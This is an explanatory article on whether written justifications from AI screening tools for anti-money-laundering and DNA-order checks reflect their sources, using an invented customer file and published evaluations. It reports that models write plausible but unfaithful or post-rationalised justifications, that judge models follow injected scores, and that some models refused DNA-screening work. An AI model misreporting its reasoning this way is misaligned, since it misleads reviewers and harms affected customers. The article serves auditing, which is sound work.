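# Whether the written justifications of AI screening tools are faithful to their sources, and what auditors need from them

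## What a screening justification is and what it can be faithful to

Due diligence is the set of checks a firm makes on a customer or partner before and during a business relationship. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, sets the international standard for banks. *Recommendation 10*, as published by FATF's Caribbean counterpart (CFATF), requires a bank to identify the customer and verify that identity from "reliable, independent source documents, data or information". The bank must also find out who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer, understand the purpose of the relationship, and monitor later transactions. If it cannot complete these checks, it must refuse the account or end the relationship, and should consider filing a suspicious transaction report. For riskier customers, it should seek more information,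 for instance from public databases and the internet.

A screening tool is software that takes over part of this work by checking a person or company against documents and lists and returning a score or decision on risk. In sanctions screening, these are official lists of people and companies the bank may not deal with. The *Sanctions Screening Guidance*, issued in January 2019 by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes the process as comparing one string of text with another. When two strings look alike, the tool raises an alert. Someone must confirm the alert before it counts as a sign of risk, or discount it as a false match. Details such as a date of birth help distinguish the sanctioned person from a namesake.

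Adverse media screening looks for published reports that link a person or company to crime, corruption or other misconduct. It has no official list to work from and no universally agreed definition of adverse media. The Wolfsberg Group's *Negative News Screening FAQs* advise firms to decide which offences they care about and at what stage, since the same affair may be reported first as an allegation, then as an investigation, a charge and perhaps a conviction.

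Outside banking, sellers of synthetic DNA screen their buyers because some sequences could help a malicious buyer build a dangerous pathogen. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, a consensus is emerging that sellers should verify every customer's identity, and the legitimacy of those who order these sequences. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, break the legitimacy check into small tasks: whether the buyer works at the institution named in the order, whether that institution does life-science research, whether the email domain belongs to it, whether the buyer or institution is on a sanctions list, and whether the buyer has published anything that explains the order.

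### From documents to a score and a text

Newer tools do this with a language model and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from documents fetched for the question. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes one such system. A program sends the customer's name to a search engine, downloads the pages and strips out menus and advertising. It cuts the remaining text into short overlapping passages, called chunks, and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. For each question about the customer, the program compares embeddings to pick the most relevant chunks and pastes them into the model's prompt. The model returns a number between 0 and 1 and a few sentences of explanation. A final call to the model merges these partial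 answers into one score and one justification, a summary that usually includes citations.

The model can only use the text it is given. If the search engine ranks a notice of acquittal too low for the tool to open, the notice cannot affect the score or appear in the justification. This is a search failure, and it needs a different remedy from the one needed when a justification leaves out a notice the tool retrieved.

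A language model used for screening generates both the score and the written justification. In older rule-based screening, the recorded reason for a decision is the rule that produced it. For example, the Wolfsberg Group mentions rules that automatically close an alert when the customer's date of birth differs from the one in the article by a year or more. When a language model outputs "0.72" and a sentence justifying it, the sentence may or may not describe what produced the number.

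Vendors nevertheless sell these texts as a record of the reasoning. Nasdaq Verafin, which supplies anti-crime software to banks, launched a set of AI agents at the end of 2025, and more than 650 financial institutions have since adopted the platform, according to The Paypers' *Nasdaq Verafin expands agentic AI workforce for financial crime detection*. The company's sanctions agent marks each alert "Acknowledge" or "Review" and attaches notes on the evidence, "ensuring every decision is defensible", according to Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Ushering in a New Era for Sanctions Compliance* (2025). Its due diligence product gives a recommendation and a summary "explaining the rationale", according to the company's *Agentic EDD Analyst Feature Sheet* (2026).

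### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a distinction, for language software in general, that helps determine whether such a summary explains anything. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can have either property without the other. The paper's example is a system in which a separate component writes the explanations after being trained on ones that people wrote. Its explanations will read well, but they need not reflect what the predicting component did. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right.

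Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. The judge may then act on reasons that played no part in the prediction. A compliance officer reading a screening justification is in much the same position.

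Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of an explanation cannot establish whether it is faithful. If the raters understood the model, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Showing that people work better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would perform better, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system decides. Similarly, a bank may find it useful to know that its analysts are faster and more accurate with AI summaries, but this does not show that the summaries are faithful.

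They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find a case where it departs from the model's reasoning. The practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. A screening tool might explain itself reliably when two birth dates plainly differ but unreliably when it has to read court reporting. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and requires that a check be capable of refuting the explanation. For example, if an explanation method gives the same output after someone randomises the model's weights, it explains nothing about the model.

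### The Keller file

Marta Keller is an invented bank customer. A screening tool gives her a risk score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the justification "high risk, convicted of fraud [D1][D4]". The tool had retrieved four documents:

- D1, a news report of a fraud charge against a Marta Keller in 2019;
- D2, a notice of her acquittal on that charge in 2021;
- D3, a company register entry for a Marta Keller, with a birth year that does not fit the person in D1;
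- D4, a blog post that repeats D1.

The justification reports a charge as a conviction, which the Wolfsberg Group's sequence of stages places at the end of a case rather than the middle. It omits the acquittal reported in D2, although the tool had access to that document. It assumes that the customer is the person in D1, although the only other biographical detail in the file points to two different women and none of the four documents establishes which of them, if either, is the customer. It also counts one source twice. Agreement between reputable sources makes a report more credible, but D4 is a blog with no reporting of its own, and the Wolfsberg Group lists blogs among the sources that are grounds for discounting an alert.

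| The tool's justification | A version faithful to the documents |
|---|---|
| "High risk, convicted of fraud [D1][D4]." | "Prosecutors charged a Marta Keller with fraud in 2019 [D1] and a court acquitted her in 2021 [D2]. A register entry under the same name has a birth year that does not fit the person charged [D3], and no retrieved document proves that the customer is that person. D4 repeats D1 and is not separate evidence. No retrieved document reports a conviction." |

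The version on the right describes the documents accurately, but alongside the old score it would be a worse explanation of the tool. Suppose the model produced 0.72 because it treated D1 and D4 as two reports of a conviction. Then the original sentence, though wrong about the documents, fairly describes why the score is high, and the corrected one hides that reason. Anyone who corrects the text therefore also needs to have the score recalculated.

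### Four questions under one word

"Faithful" is therefore ambiguous in this field, and the research literature uses it inconsistently. Some writers on RAG call an answer faithful when the retrieved documents support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls that property correctness and reserves "faithfulness" for citations that also reflect how the model reached its answer. For screening, asking four questions is clearer.

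A sentence has *source support* if the document it cites contains what the sentence attributes to it. Acelas and colleagues use a strict version, in which a claim fails if the cited source contradicts it, if no cited source bears on it, or if it presents speculation as established fact. "Convicted of fraud [D1]" clearly fails, and a reader with D1 open can see this without knowing anything about the model.

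*Causal reliance* is about the document and the model: did the cited document change what the model wrote or decided? Wallat and colleagues give the case of a model that answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and then cites a retrieved page that happens to agree. The citation is correct, and it would look exactly the same if the model had taken the answer from the page. They call this post-rationalisation, and a post-rationalised citation is one the model attaches to an answer it reached without using that source. Reading will not expose it. Someone has to intervene, most simply with a removal test: take the document away, rerun the tool, and see whether the decision and the justification change. (The formal definition of a faithful citation combines this condition with source support.)

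*Decision consistency* is whether the result follows from the stated reasons, for example whether the reasons given for a score of 0.72 support that score. Checking this requires a standard outside the text, such as a written scale of how much a charge, an acquittal or a conviction counts toward the score. An acquittal need not bring a score down to zero. The Wolfsberg Group points out that a bank may satisfy itself that allegations are false and still face a risk to its reputation. But if a bank keeps Keller's score up for that reason, the justification must include it.

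*Completeness* is whether the justification includes the retrieved evidence that points against its conclusion or would change the decision. It does not require a mention of every page, so a complete justification can omit D4 but not D2. Completeness differs from what Wallat and colleagues call comprehensiveness, which is whether the key points of an answer carry citations. A justification could cite a source for each of its statements and still omit the acquittal.

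A good result on one question is no evidence of a good result on the others, as a few variants of the Keller justification show. The removal tests in the table remove D1 and D4 together because either one alone would supply the same story.

| Justification | What a check finds | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Charged with fraud in 2019 [D1]" | D1 reports the charge, but the tool gives the same statement and score without D1 and D4 | Source support | Causal reliance |
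| "Convicted of fraud [D1]" | The score falls without D1 and D4, but D1 reports only a charge | Causal reliance | Source support |
| "Convicted of fraud [D1]", score 0.72 | A fraud conviction would warrant a high score, but the text omits D2 and D3 | Decision consistency | Completeness |
| "Charged in 2019 [D1], acquitted in 2021 [D2], birth year does not fit [D3]", score 0.72 | The contrary evidence is all there, but the score suits a convicted fraudster | Completeness | Decision consistency |

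### Who depends on the answer

Keller may lose a bank account over a crime of which a court acquitted her, or which concerned somebody else. European law already recognises the harm that outdated reports can do. In *GC and Others*, a 2019 case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a search engine can be obliged to remove links to pages about an earlier stage of legal proceedings from the results for a person's name, if those pages no longer match the current situation (FRA, *CJEU Case C-136/17/ Judgment*). The search engine must first weigh that person's rights against the public's. Causal reliance also matters to Keller. If her score came from something other than the fraud story, she can send the bank her acquittal and have the sentence corrected, but her score will still be 0.72.

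A reviewer could easily accept the bad justification because it is short, it has two citations, and D1 does contain the right name next to the word "fraud". Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are beginning to worry about staff overlooking errors made by models that are usually right. A reviewer who sees only the cited documents cannot discover D2.

The bank needs a true record of why it acted. The Wolfsberg Group advises firms to record the logic behind every alert decision, including decisions to discount an alert. An unfaithful justification can do as much damage in those cases, because a plausible explanation of why two people merely share a name may let a real offender through. Banks also rely on these justifications when they repair their tools. If a bank concludes from Keller's file that the model misreads court reports, when the name alone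 drove the score, it will fix the wrong component.

Auditors usually review a sample of files after the decisions have been made. They cannot reconstruct Keller's file by searching again because, as the Wolfsberg Group warns, pages disappear or change and search engines return different results to different users at different times. Auditors need the cited documents as the tool retrieved them to check source support, and the uncited ones as well to check completeness. To check decision consistency, they need the scale used for the score. To test causal reliance, they need a working copy of the tool, with the same model and settings, so they can rerun the file with documents removed.

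## An adverse-media agent that writes a reason for every score

Chernakov and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg built an agent that takes up to ten web pages for each person and asks a language model three questions about each page. The model answers each question with a score and a justification. A last call to the model turns these answers into a final score, the Adverse Media Index, and a summary. Counting the summary, the agent can write 31 reasons for one person. Their paper, completed in December 2025, describes the steps in enough detail to show where the summary can misrepresent the pages.

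### From ten search results to thirty scores

The agent needs only a name, although the user can add details such as a date of birth or an employer. It queries Google's search interface and, in the experiments, takes the top ten results. A filter can remove social media profiles, generic directory sites and file formats the program cannot read. This reduces noise but can also remove relevant evidence. Courts often publish judgments as PDF files and some company registers look like directories, so in the Keller file the acquittal (D2) and the register entry (D3) are more likely to be filtered out than the news report and the blog post.

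If one of the remaining pages times out, returns an error or contains malformed code, the agent logs the failure and computes the index without it. The final call to the model receives answers about the pages that loaded and, as far as the paper describes, nothing about the others. A summary written from seven pages therefore reads like one written from ten, and a reviewer has to open the log to tell them apart.

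The agent cuts each page into chunks of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 500 for models that run on the user's own machines. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 10% so that a fact on a boundary isn't lost. Only the chunks that best match a question go into the prompt. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words, so a short news report fits in one or two chunks and probably loses nothing. But a long court judgment may have forty pages on the prosecution's allegations and one paragraph on the acquittal. A question about how negative the document is may well match the allegations better, which could leave the acquittal out of the prompt.

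The three questions are these:

- Identity: how confident is the model that the document "describes a person named" X?
- Negativity: how negative is the description of X, considering only explicitly stated facts?
- Risk: how high-risk is the activity attributed to X, again using only what the document explicitly states?

Chernakov and colleagues label the identity question "identity matching", but its wording tests only for a name, so any article about any Marta Keller deserves a 1. The other two questions are restricted to stated facts, which is sensible because a model might otherwise score a person from what it learned in training. The risk question is ambiguous, however. A notice of acquittal has to name the crime, so D2 does in a sense attribute fraud to Keller while clearing her of it. One model might answer 0.9 because fraud is serious and another 0.1 because the court rejected the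 accusation, and either answer would be defensible.

The model also scores each page separately, so D2 cannot lower D1's score at this stage, and D4 gets much the same score as D1 even though it only repeats it. The agent stores each page's address, title and retrieval time. The paper does not list publication date among these details, and it acknowledges that the system gives old and recent material equal weight. Unless the dates appear in the page's text, the model has no way to determine that the acquittal came two years after the charge.

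### What an average does to one serious article

Once the model has scored all the pages, the agent averages the scores for each question. If one article in ten describes a grave fraud and scores 0.9 for risk, while the other nine are harmless and score 0, the mean is 0.09. Ten pages of faint gossip scoring 0.09 each would give the same mean. Six of the ten pages would have to score 0.9 to push the mean above 0.5. The mean thus measures how much of a person's search results concerns misconduct, which depends on how famous the affair is and how much else there is to read about that person. It is a poor measure of how bad the worst well-founded report is.

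Page failures also change the mean. If three of the nine harmless pages fail to load, it rises from 0.09 to 0.13 without any new information about the customer. The effect is larger in Keller's file. If D1 and D4 each have a risk score of 0.9, D2 has 0.2 and D3 has 0, the mean is 0.50. It rises to 0.60 if the page with the acquittal fails to load. If someone instead removes D4 because it is a copy, the mean falls to 0.37.

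Averaging each question separately does further damage, because it breaks the link between whom a page is about and what it reports. Take two customers, each with one page about them and one about a namesake, and assume that the identity score really does tell the two apart:

| Customer | Own page | Namesake's page | Mean identity | Mean risk | Risk weighted by identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
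| Honest, with a fraudulent namesake | identity 1.0, risk 0 | identity 0.1, risk 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Fraudulent, with an honest namesake | identity 1.0, risk 0.9 | identity 0.1, risk 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

The mean risk is the same for the honest customer and the fraudster. The last column separates them by averaging the risk scores with each page weighted by its identity score. This works only if the identity score is meaningful. With the paper's wording of the question, all four pages would score about 1.0 for identity, and the weighted average would be 0.45 for both customers.

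It is unclear how much this affects the final score. Chernakov and colleagues list the inputs to the last step as the questions, the scores for each document and the justifications, but not the means. If the list is complete, the model receives the lone 0.9 among the zeros and can give it more weight than an average would. A bank that displays the means to its staff, or sorts its queue by them, would reintroduce the problem.

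### A verdict written without the articles

The list of inputs also omits the text of the pages. The model that writes the final summary answers the question "How high-risk is doing business with this person, based on the context?" from up to thirty scores and thirty short justifications. If its summary cites D1, it cites a page whose text was not in the prompt. This reading relies on the paper's description alone, because the paper calls the software open-source but gives no address for the code.

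For Keller, the justification for D1 might correctly mention a fraud charge, while the one for D4 refers loosely to "her fraud". The verdict step cannot look up which is right. Chernakov and colleagues expect the model to consider how consistent the evidence is across documents, and here two documents seem to agree. The model could then easily write "convicted of fraud" by mistake and would have difficulty catching the error. The prompt also lacks the written scale needed to check decision consistency.

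When a model writes summaries from other summaries, a mistake in an early one becomes source material for the next. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, studied a method that splits a long text into sections, summarises each and merges the summaries level by level into one. They warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce.

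Ou and Lapata's remedy was to give the merging step some of the original text, either in place of the earlier summaries or alongside them as supporting evidence. They tried three ways of choosing the passages: a program that extracts key sentences, a search that uses the summary as its query, and citations that the model itself supplies. They tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on 151 sets of US federal court documents and 194 books, averaging more than 130,000 tokens each. On almost every automatic measure, the best system was one that used source passages. With the smaller model, two of the variants that replaced summaries with source text gained about ten points on the books in a measure of agreement with the original. The model's own citations were the least effective method overall, and Ou and Lapata found it difficult to get the model to cite accurately.

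The Luxembourg agent merges only once and its inputs are far shorter, so errors have fewer chances to build up and the gains may be smaller. The remedy would still be easy to apply, because three chunks of 1,000 tokens from each of ten pages come to 30,000 tokens, less than a quarter of what Llama 3.1 accepts in one prompt. *SPD-RAG* (2026), which assigns a separate model agent to each document, already adopts Ou and Lapata's approach when it combines the agents' findings. An adverse-media tool that did the same could at least compare "her fraud" with the sentence it came from.

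The scores in the prompt are a separate worry, because a model may follow them. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, found this in a pipeline that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. An earlier component supplies a risk score, and a language model acting as judge reads the evidence, gives a verdict and writes a justification that cites regulations. When the researchers kept the evidence fixed and injected different scores, the judge's verdict followed the injected score across 76 bundles of evidence and four underlying models. Removing the score from the judge's prompt did not solve the problem, because the component that gathered the evidence had already seen the score and the evidence still reflected it.

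That judge had unusually little information because the transaction features were anonymous numbers, and the stronger models decided correctly when the researchers stated the facts explicitly. Court reporting is easier to read than unlabelled numbers, so a verdict step in adverse media screening might rely less on the scores. However, the Luxembourg agent's final step has only sentences that a model wrote to accompany a score, and a sentence written to justify 0.9 will probably still imply a high score after someone deletes the number.

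An auditor can easily adapt the experiment by changing D1's risk score from 0.9 to 0.1, leaving its justification as it is, and running the last step again. If the final score drops sharply, the risk score had an effect that the summary attributes to the fraud charge.

Chaughule and colleagues also measured how much each component of the Bitcoin pipeline contributed to its flags, by switching components off in every combination and averaging the difference each one made. A fixed rule on wallet scores, which could flag a transaction without the judge, received about 94% of the credit. The judge's written justification was therefore no guide to what had flagged the case. Chernakov and colleagues describe no such override, and in their agent the model that writes the summary also sets the final score. This removes one way for the stated reason to differ from the actual basis for the score, but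 it doesn't show which parts of the prompt influenced the model.

### Separating the scores of four groups

Chernakov and colleagues tested the agent on four groups of people. The "clean" names belong to computer scientists who publish heavily at major conferences. Politically exposed persons, who hold or have held prominent public office, come from OpenSanctions, a public database that gathers official lists from around the world. So do the people on regulators' watchlists, which record such things as fines, bans and investor warnings. The highest-risk group is on the sanctions list of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. Three models ran the same procedure, all of them fast, inexpensive ones from 2025. The mean final scores were:

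| Group | GPT-4.1-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean names | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| Politically exposed persons | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.179 |
| People on the US sanctions list | 0.730 | 0.819 | 0.863 |

All three models put the groups in the same order, with a wide gap between the clean names and the people under sanctions. The agent evidently finds relevant pages and uses them to give higher scores to people with worse public records. This is a respectable result for a system that needs no training examples.

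The result also comes from the easiest cases. A plain lookup in the US sanctions list would separate the sanctioned people from the computer scientists without a language model, and a web search for a sanctioned person is likely to turn up the sanctions themselves. The computer scientists are easy because a prolific researcher has a homepage, a university profile and pages of publications, which can fill the top ten results before any namesake appears. Marta Keller has no such presence, so many of her results may be about other people with her name. The low scores for clean names therefore probably understate how often the agent would raise a false alarm about an ordinary bank customer.

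The middle groups are harder to interpret. Chernakov and colleagues call their scores "appropriately graduated", but they also describe politically exposed persons as likely to have adverse media and as positive examples for the test. This group's average score is below 0.09. Perhaps most of them have no adverse coverage, or perhaps one serious article is obscured by nine unremarkable ones. People on watchlists have at least come to a regulator's attention, yet they average below 0.18, so a bank that investigated only scores above 0.5 would miss a typical member of the group. The paper doesn't report the number of people in each group or the share of errors at any cut-off, so readers can't tell a sound low score from a missed case. Chernakov and colleagues also regard turning the scores into reliable probabilities as an unsolved problem.

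None of these figures measures whether the justifications are correct. Shuffling the final summaries among the sanctioned people would leave every number in the table unchanged. A high score for a sanctioned person counts as a success even if the summary names the wrong crime, reports a charge as a conviction or describes another person with the same name.

### Justification quality

One of the four measures Chernakov and colleagues planned to use is "justification quality", which they define as whether the justifications accurately reflect the documents and logically support the scores. This combines what the previous section called source support and decision consistency. In the results section, they report score separation and the distribution of scores, but give no figures for justification quality or for the fourth measure, processing time and cost. Yet they conclude in the discussion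 that the trail of scores and justifications "provides defensible evidence of due diligence".

The same discussion gives good reasons to doubt it. The authors warn that a model may generate plausible but factually incorrect justifications, which could lead to wrong risk assessments. They expect retrieval to reduce the problem but not remove it. They also admit that the system may merge two people who share a name, or fail to connect reports that spell one person's name differently. They call human review of the justifications an essential safeguard, particularly when the stakes are high. Raphaël Frank, one of the three authors, similarly argues in the University of Luxembourg's *Across Disciplines* (2026), an interview about AI and financial crime, that modern AI systems are increasingly able to offer "transparent, fact-based reasoning", but that people must supervise the agent's recommendations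 and make the final decision.

These positions are compatible only if the reviewer can tell a good justification from a bad one, which the reviewer can't do from the summary alone. The trail proves only that the bank ran a search on a certain day and what the tool wrote about the results. If the summary says Keller was convicted when she was only charged, the trail is also evidence that the bank kept a false statement about her on file.

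In the experiments, however, the agent recorded all scores, justifications and metadata, and it can store search results so that a later run starts from the same ones. With the page text stored as well, an auditor could find where an error arose by comparing each of the thirty intermediate justifications with the chunks the model read, and then comparing the summary with those justifications. If the justification for D4 already mentions a conviction, the model misread the page. If all the intermediate justifications mention only a charge, the error arose in the final step, and better retrieval would not fix it.

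The closest published measurement, which covers other agents, is *KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026), a benchmark from the software vendor Taktile. It tested 31 configurations of adverse-media agents on 47 real businesses that compliance specialists had already researched. A language model with web search graded reports by the agents and by human analysts without knowing which was which. It gave up to five points each for completeness, identifying the right company, source quality and the right level of severity, which includes telling allegations from convictions. The agents averaged 14.60 out of 20 and the analysts 13.50. In one case the human analyst recorded two articles about a completed conviction as mere allegations, the reverse of the mistake in Keller's file.

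So the human work that such a tool replaces is not a reliable standard for judging it, at least if the grading model's scores are sound. The benchmark also shows that a persuasive report is not necessarily an accurate one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first when a model compared pairs of reports and selected the better one to give a reviewer. But Sonnet scored 77.0% on finding the right categories of risk, while Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked third for its reports, scored 87.7%. Ahn and colleagues attribute Sonnet's lead to clear, confident writing and note that its evidence was thinner.

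They also ran some agents three times on every business with identical inputs. The configuration with Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent risk categories 83.3% of the time, which they consider about as good as the agreement between senior analysts. This complicates the removal test. If an agent's answer changes in one case out of six with identical inputs, a different answer after removing D1 may be due to chance. The auditor also has to run the full file several times and check whether removing the document changes the answer more than repeated runs do.

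The most reassuring figure in the benchmark is a hallucination rate of 0%. Ahn and colleagues based it on the agents' false positives, the findings that the human specialists would not have flagged, each of which cited a real page that they could open. Most were genuine but marginal reports, such as old stories or cases that never went beyond an allegation. The rate does not cover what the agents wrote about those pages, or the findings that were correct. An agent could flag the right company, link to a genuine court notice and misreport the court's decision without raising the rate.

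## Whether the cited page supports the sentence

The 0% hallucination rate in Taktile's benchmark meant only that the cited pages existed. Acelas and colleagues also graded whether the cited pages supported the screener's claims. Their study, published in July 2026, compared five language models with human experts at screening buyers of synthetic DNA.

### Forty-one buyers of synthetic DNA

The 41 customers in the test are based on real researchers whom Acelas and colleagues found through publications, patents and news reports. Each profile has a name, an institution, an email address and an invented order for a "sequence of concern", one that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Sixteen customers were academics with a record of laboratory work on such sequences, and eleven worked at companies with a similar record. Seven belonged to institutions on the US Consolidated Screening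 List, the American government's combined list of sanctioned and restricted parties. The other seven were life scientists with no relevant background, so a careful screener should notice that their orders don't fit their work.

The screener carried out the five checks listed in the first section. For affiliation, type of institution, email domain and sanctions, it returned "flag", "no flag" or "undetermined". A flag could mean that it had found a concern or that it could not find the information. The fifth check, a search for earlier work, required only a list of sources.

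The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4, and the open-source MiniMax M2 and GLM 4.6. Each did the work twice, once with only web search and once with four specialist tools added. These tools searched the Consolidated Screening List, the life-science index Europe PMC, and the profiles and publication lists in ORCID, a register of researchers. Acelas and colleagues left out several other models, including GPT-5, because those models often refused the task on biosecurity grounds. The human experts were two of the paper's co-authors, who develop screening tools or standards. Each handled about half of the customers, taking 15.6 minutes per customer on average.

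### What counted as a supported claim

A response passed on *source quality* if every source it cited existed independently of the customer and had editorial oversight. Government registers, peer-reviewed papers and patents qualified, but LinkedIn, personal websites, Wikipedia and social media did not.

*Source fidelity* is the strict version of source support described in the first section. "Convicted of fraud [D1][D4]" would fail on fidelity, and also on quality because D4 is a blog.

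The benchmark automatically passed statements that something was absent, such as "no matching records found", on source fidelity because it is hard to cite a source for a negative. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but in screening such a statement often clears a customer, and a model could write it without searching and still pass. To test the statement, an auditor needs the log of searches, because no cited page can prove that a search took place.

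The lead author graded the flags by hand, knowing which screener had produced each one. The other measures required 5,412 judgements, so Acelas and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, make them. The lead author then regraded 135 of these judgements without seeing the model's grades and agreed with 83% of them. The paper reports chance agreement of 63% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.63. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. These figures are inconsistent, because chance agreement of 63% would give a kappa of (0.83 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63), or 0.54. Either way, the grader was useful but made many mistakes. It also came from the same model family as the screener that did best.

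### Accurate flags and inaccurate sentences

Gemini 2.5 Pro with the specialist tools chose the right flag in 90.2% of cases and the experts in 89.0%, a difference of two verdicts out of 164 (four tasks for each of 41 customers). Across all measures, Gemini with these tools passed 89.8% of the tests and the experts passed 79.7%. The worst of the ten model configurations, Gemini with web search alone, passed 83.7%.

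All ten configurations scored higher than the experts on source fidelity, but the difference was statistically significant for only three. The comparison somewhat favours the models because Acelas and colleagues had refined the prompts over several rounds, while the experts worked from an earlier version of the instructions and never saw the exact grading rules.

About 15% of responses contained some factual inaccuracy by the source fidelity measure, but these hardly ever led to a wrong flag. In a sample of 126 wrong flags, Acelas and colleagues traced only one to a misread source. About 40% occurred because the screener departed from the written criteria, and 26% because it didn't find information that other screeners had found. A company that checks only whether its decisions are accurate would therefore miss most of the false sentences in its files.

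Gemini with the tools cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for the experts. The model accounted for $0.10 of that (the average for all five models with tools was $0.23). The other $1.08 paid for a person to read the report and decide whether to ship the order. At the paper's wage of $54 an hour, that covers 72 seconds of the person's time. Nobody can open and read the sources for five tasks in that time, so the saving depends on accepting most citations unread.

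The specialist databases improved the four verification tasks, particularly the sanctions check, but made the models worse at finding earlier work. Models with access to the databases ran fewer web searches and missed patents and news articles, which Europe PMC and ORCID mostly do not cover. Results worsened mainly for customers from industry. A bank that connects its tool to a commercial news archive should check whether the tool then runs fewer web searches and misses relevant pages, because a notice of acquittal may appear only on a court's website.

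The models missed an email address flag in 15.0% of cases for customers in China, against less than 5% elsewhere, mostly because they accepted reputable researchers who used personal addresses. With 12 Chinese customers and ten configurations, that is 18 of 120 verdicts, and two customers could account for all of them. The rule is also debatable. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* reports that, according to sellers of synthetic DNA, legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses too. Some of these errors may therefore be sensible judgements that broke a crude rule, but a reviewer can recognise them only if the justification mentions the personal address and cites other proof of the affiliation.

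A sample of 41 can reliably reveal only differences of about 10 to 14 percentage points or more in flag accuracy. The researchers found everyone in the sample through public records, so it leaves out most students, technicians and staff of secretive start-ups. All the models date from before November 2025, and newer ones now exist. According to *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a blog post about the preprint, a screening service called Cliver was released alongside the paper, and sellers can call it from their own software instead of building one. The post gives the result as 90% for the best model and about 80% for humans, but these are overall pass rates. A seller considering Cliver should know that humans and the best model were level on the flags themselves.

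### Checking a justification claim by claim

Researchers who check citations on a larger scale usually split the text into claims, find the passage in the cited document that bears on each claim, and label the claim supported, contradicted or absent.

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can change its score. "Convicted of fraud in 2019" fails as a single claim about Keller. Split into three claims, it scores two out of three, because the cited page supports a fraud case and the year 2019 but doesn't mention a conviction. Finer splitting shows more precisely what is wrong, but it also raises the sentence's score.

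A language model asked to find the supporting passage may invent one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by making the model copy the supporting passages word for word. The system rejects any passage that does not appear verbatim in the source, then tests whether the passages together support the sentence. An auditor could easily do the same if the bank has stored the pages.

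The label depends on which documents the checker reads. D1 contains nothing about a conviction, so a checker that reads only D1 will label the conviction absent. If it also reads D2, it can label the conviction contradicted, which is a much more serious finding. Many citations also support a claim only in part. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 genuine citations that three models gave in answers to biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. Any study that allows only "supported" and "unsupported" has to count the partly supported claims as one or the other.

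Two ratios summarise the labels. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a citation that have adequate support from the sources they cite. Suppose Keller's justification reads: "Prosecutors charged a Marta Keller with fraud in 2019 [D1][D4]. A court convicted her [D1]. The company register lists a Marta Keller."

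| Claim | Citation | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors charged a Marta Keller with fraud in 2019 | D1 | Supported |
| Prosecutors charged a Marta Keller with fraud in 2019 | D4 | Supported |
| A court convicted her | D1 | Absent |
| The company register lists a Marta Keller | None | Citation missing |

Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 2/3. Only one of the three claims has adequate support from its own citations, so recall is 1/3. The register claim is true, and D3 would support it, but a reader cannot trace it. Deleting the last two sentences would raise both ratios to 100%, but the justification would still omit the acquittal.

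Published studies define these ratios differently. Under the precision prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a passage counts if it supports "some key points" of a statement. D1 names Keller and reports a fraud case, so it might well pass as a source for the conviction, and precision would be 100%. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the stricter kind of precision, under the name "citation accuracy". Its "citation thoroughness" is the number of accurate citations divided by the number of statement-source pairs in which the source supports the statement. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate and ten supporting pairs exist, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10. Thoroughness is a poor target for screening, because a justification would score higher for citing D4 as well as D1, even though D4 is only a copy.

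### Audits of cited AI reports

Several audits examine deep-research agents, which search the web many times and write a long report with citations. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine such agents and AI search engines in August 2025. GPT-5's citation accuracy was 79.1% in deep-research mode but only 31.4% with ordinary web search. A model's name is therefore a poor guide to how reliable its citations are, since the way a product searches and writes can matter as much as the model.

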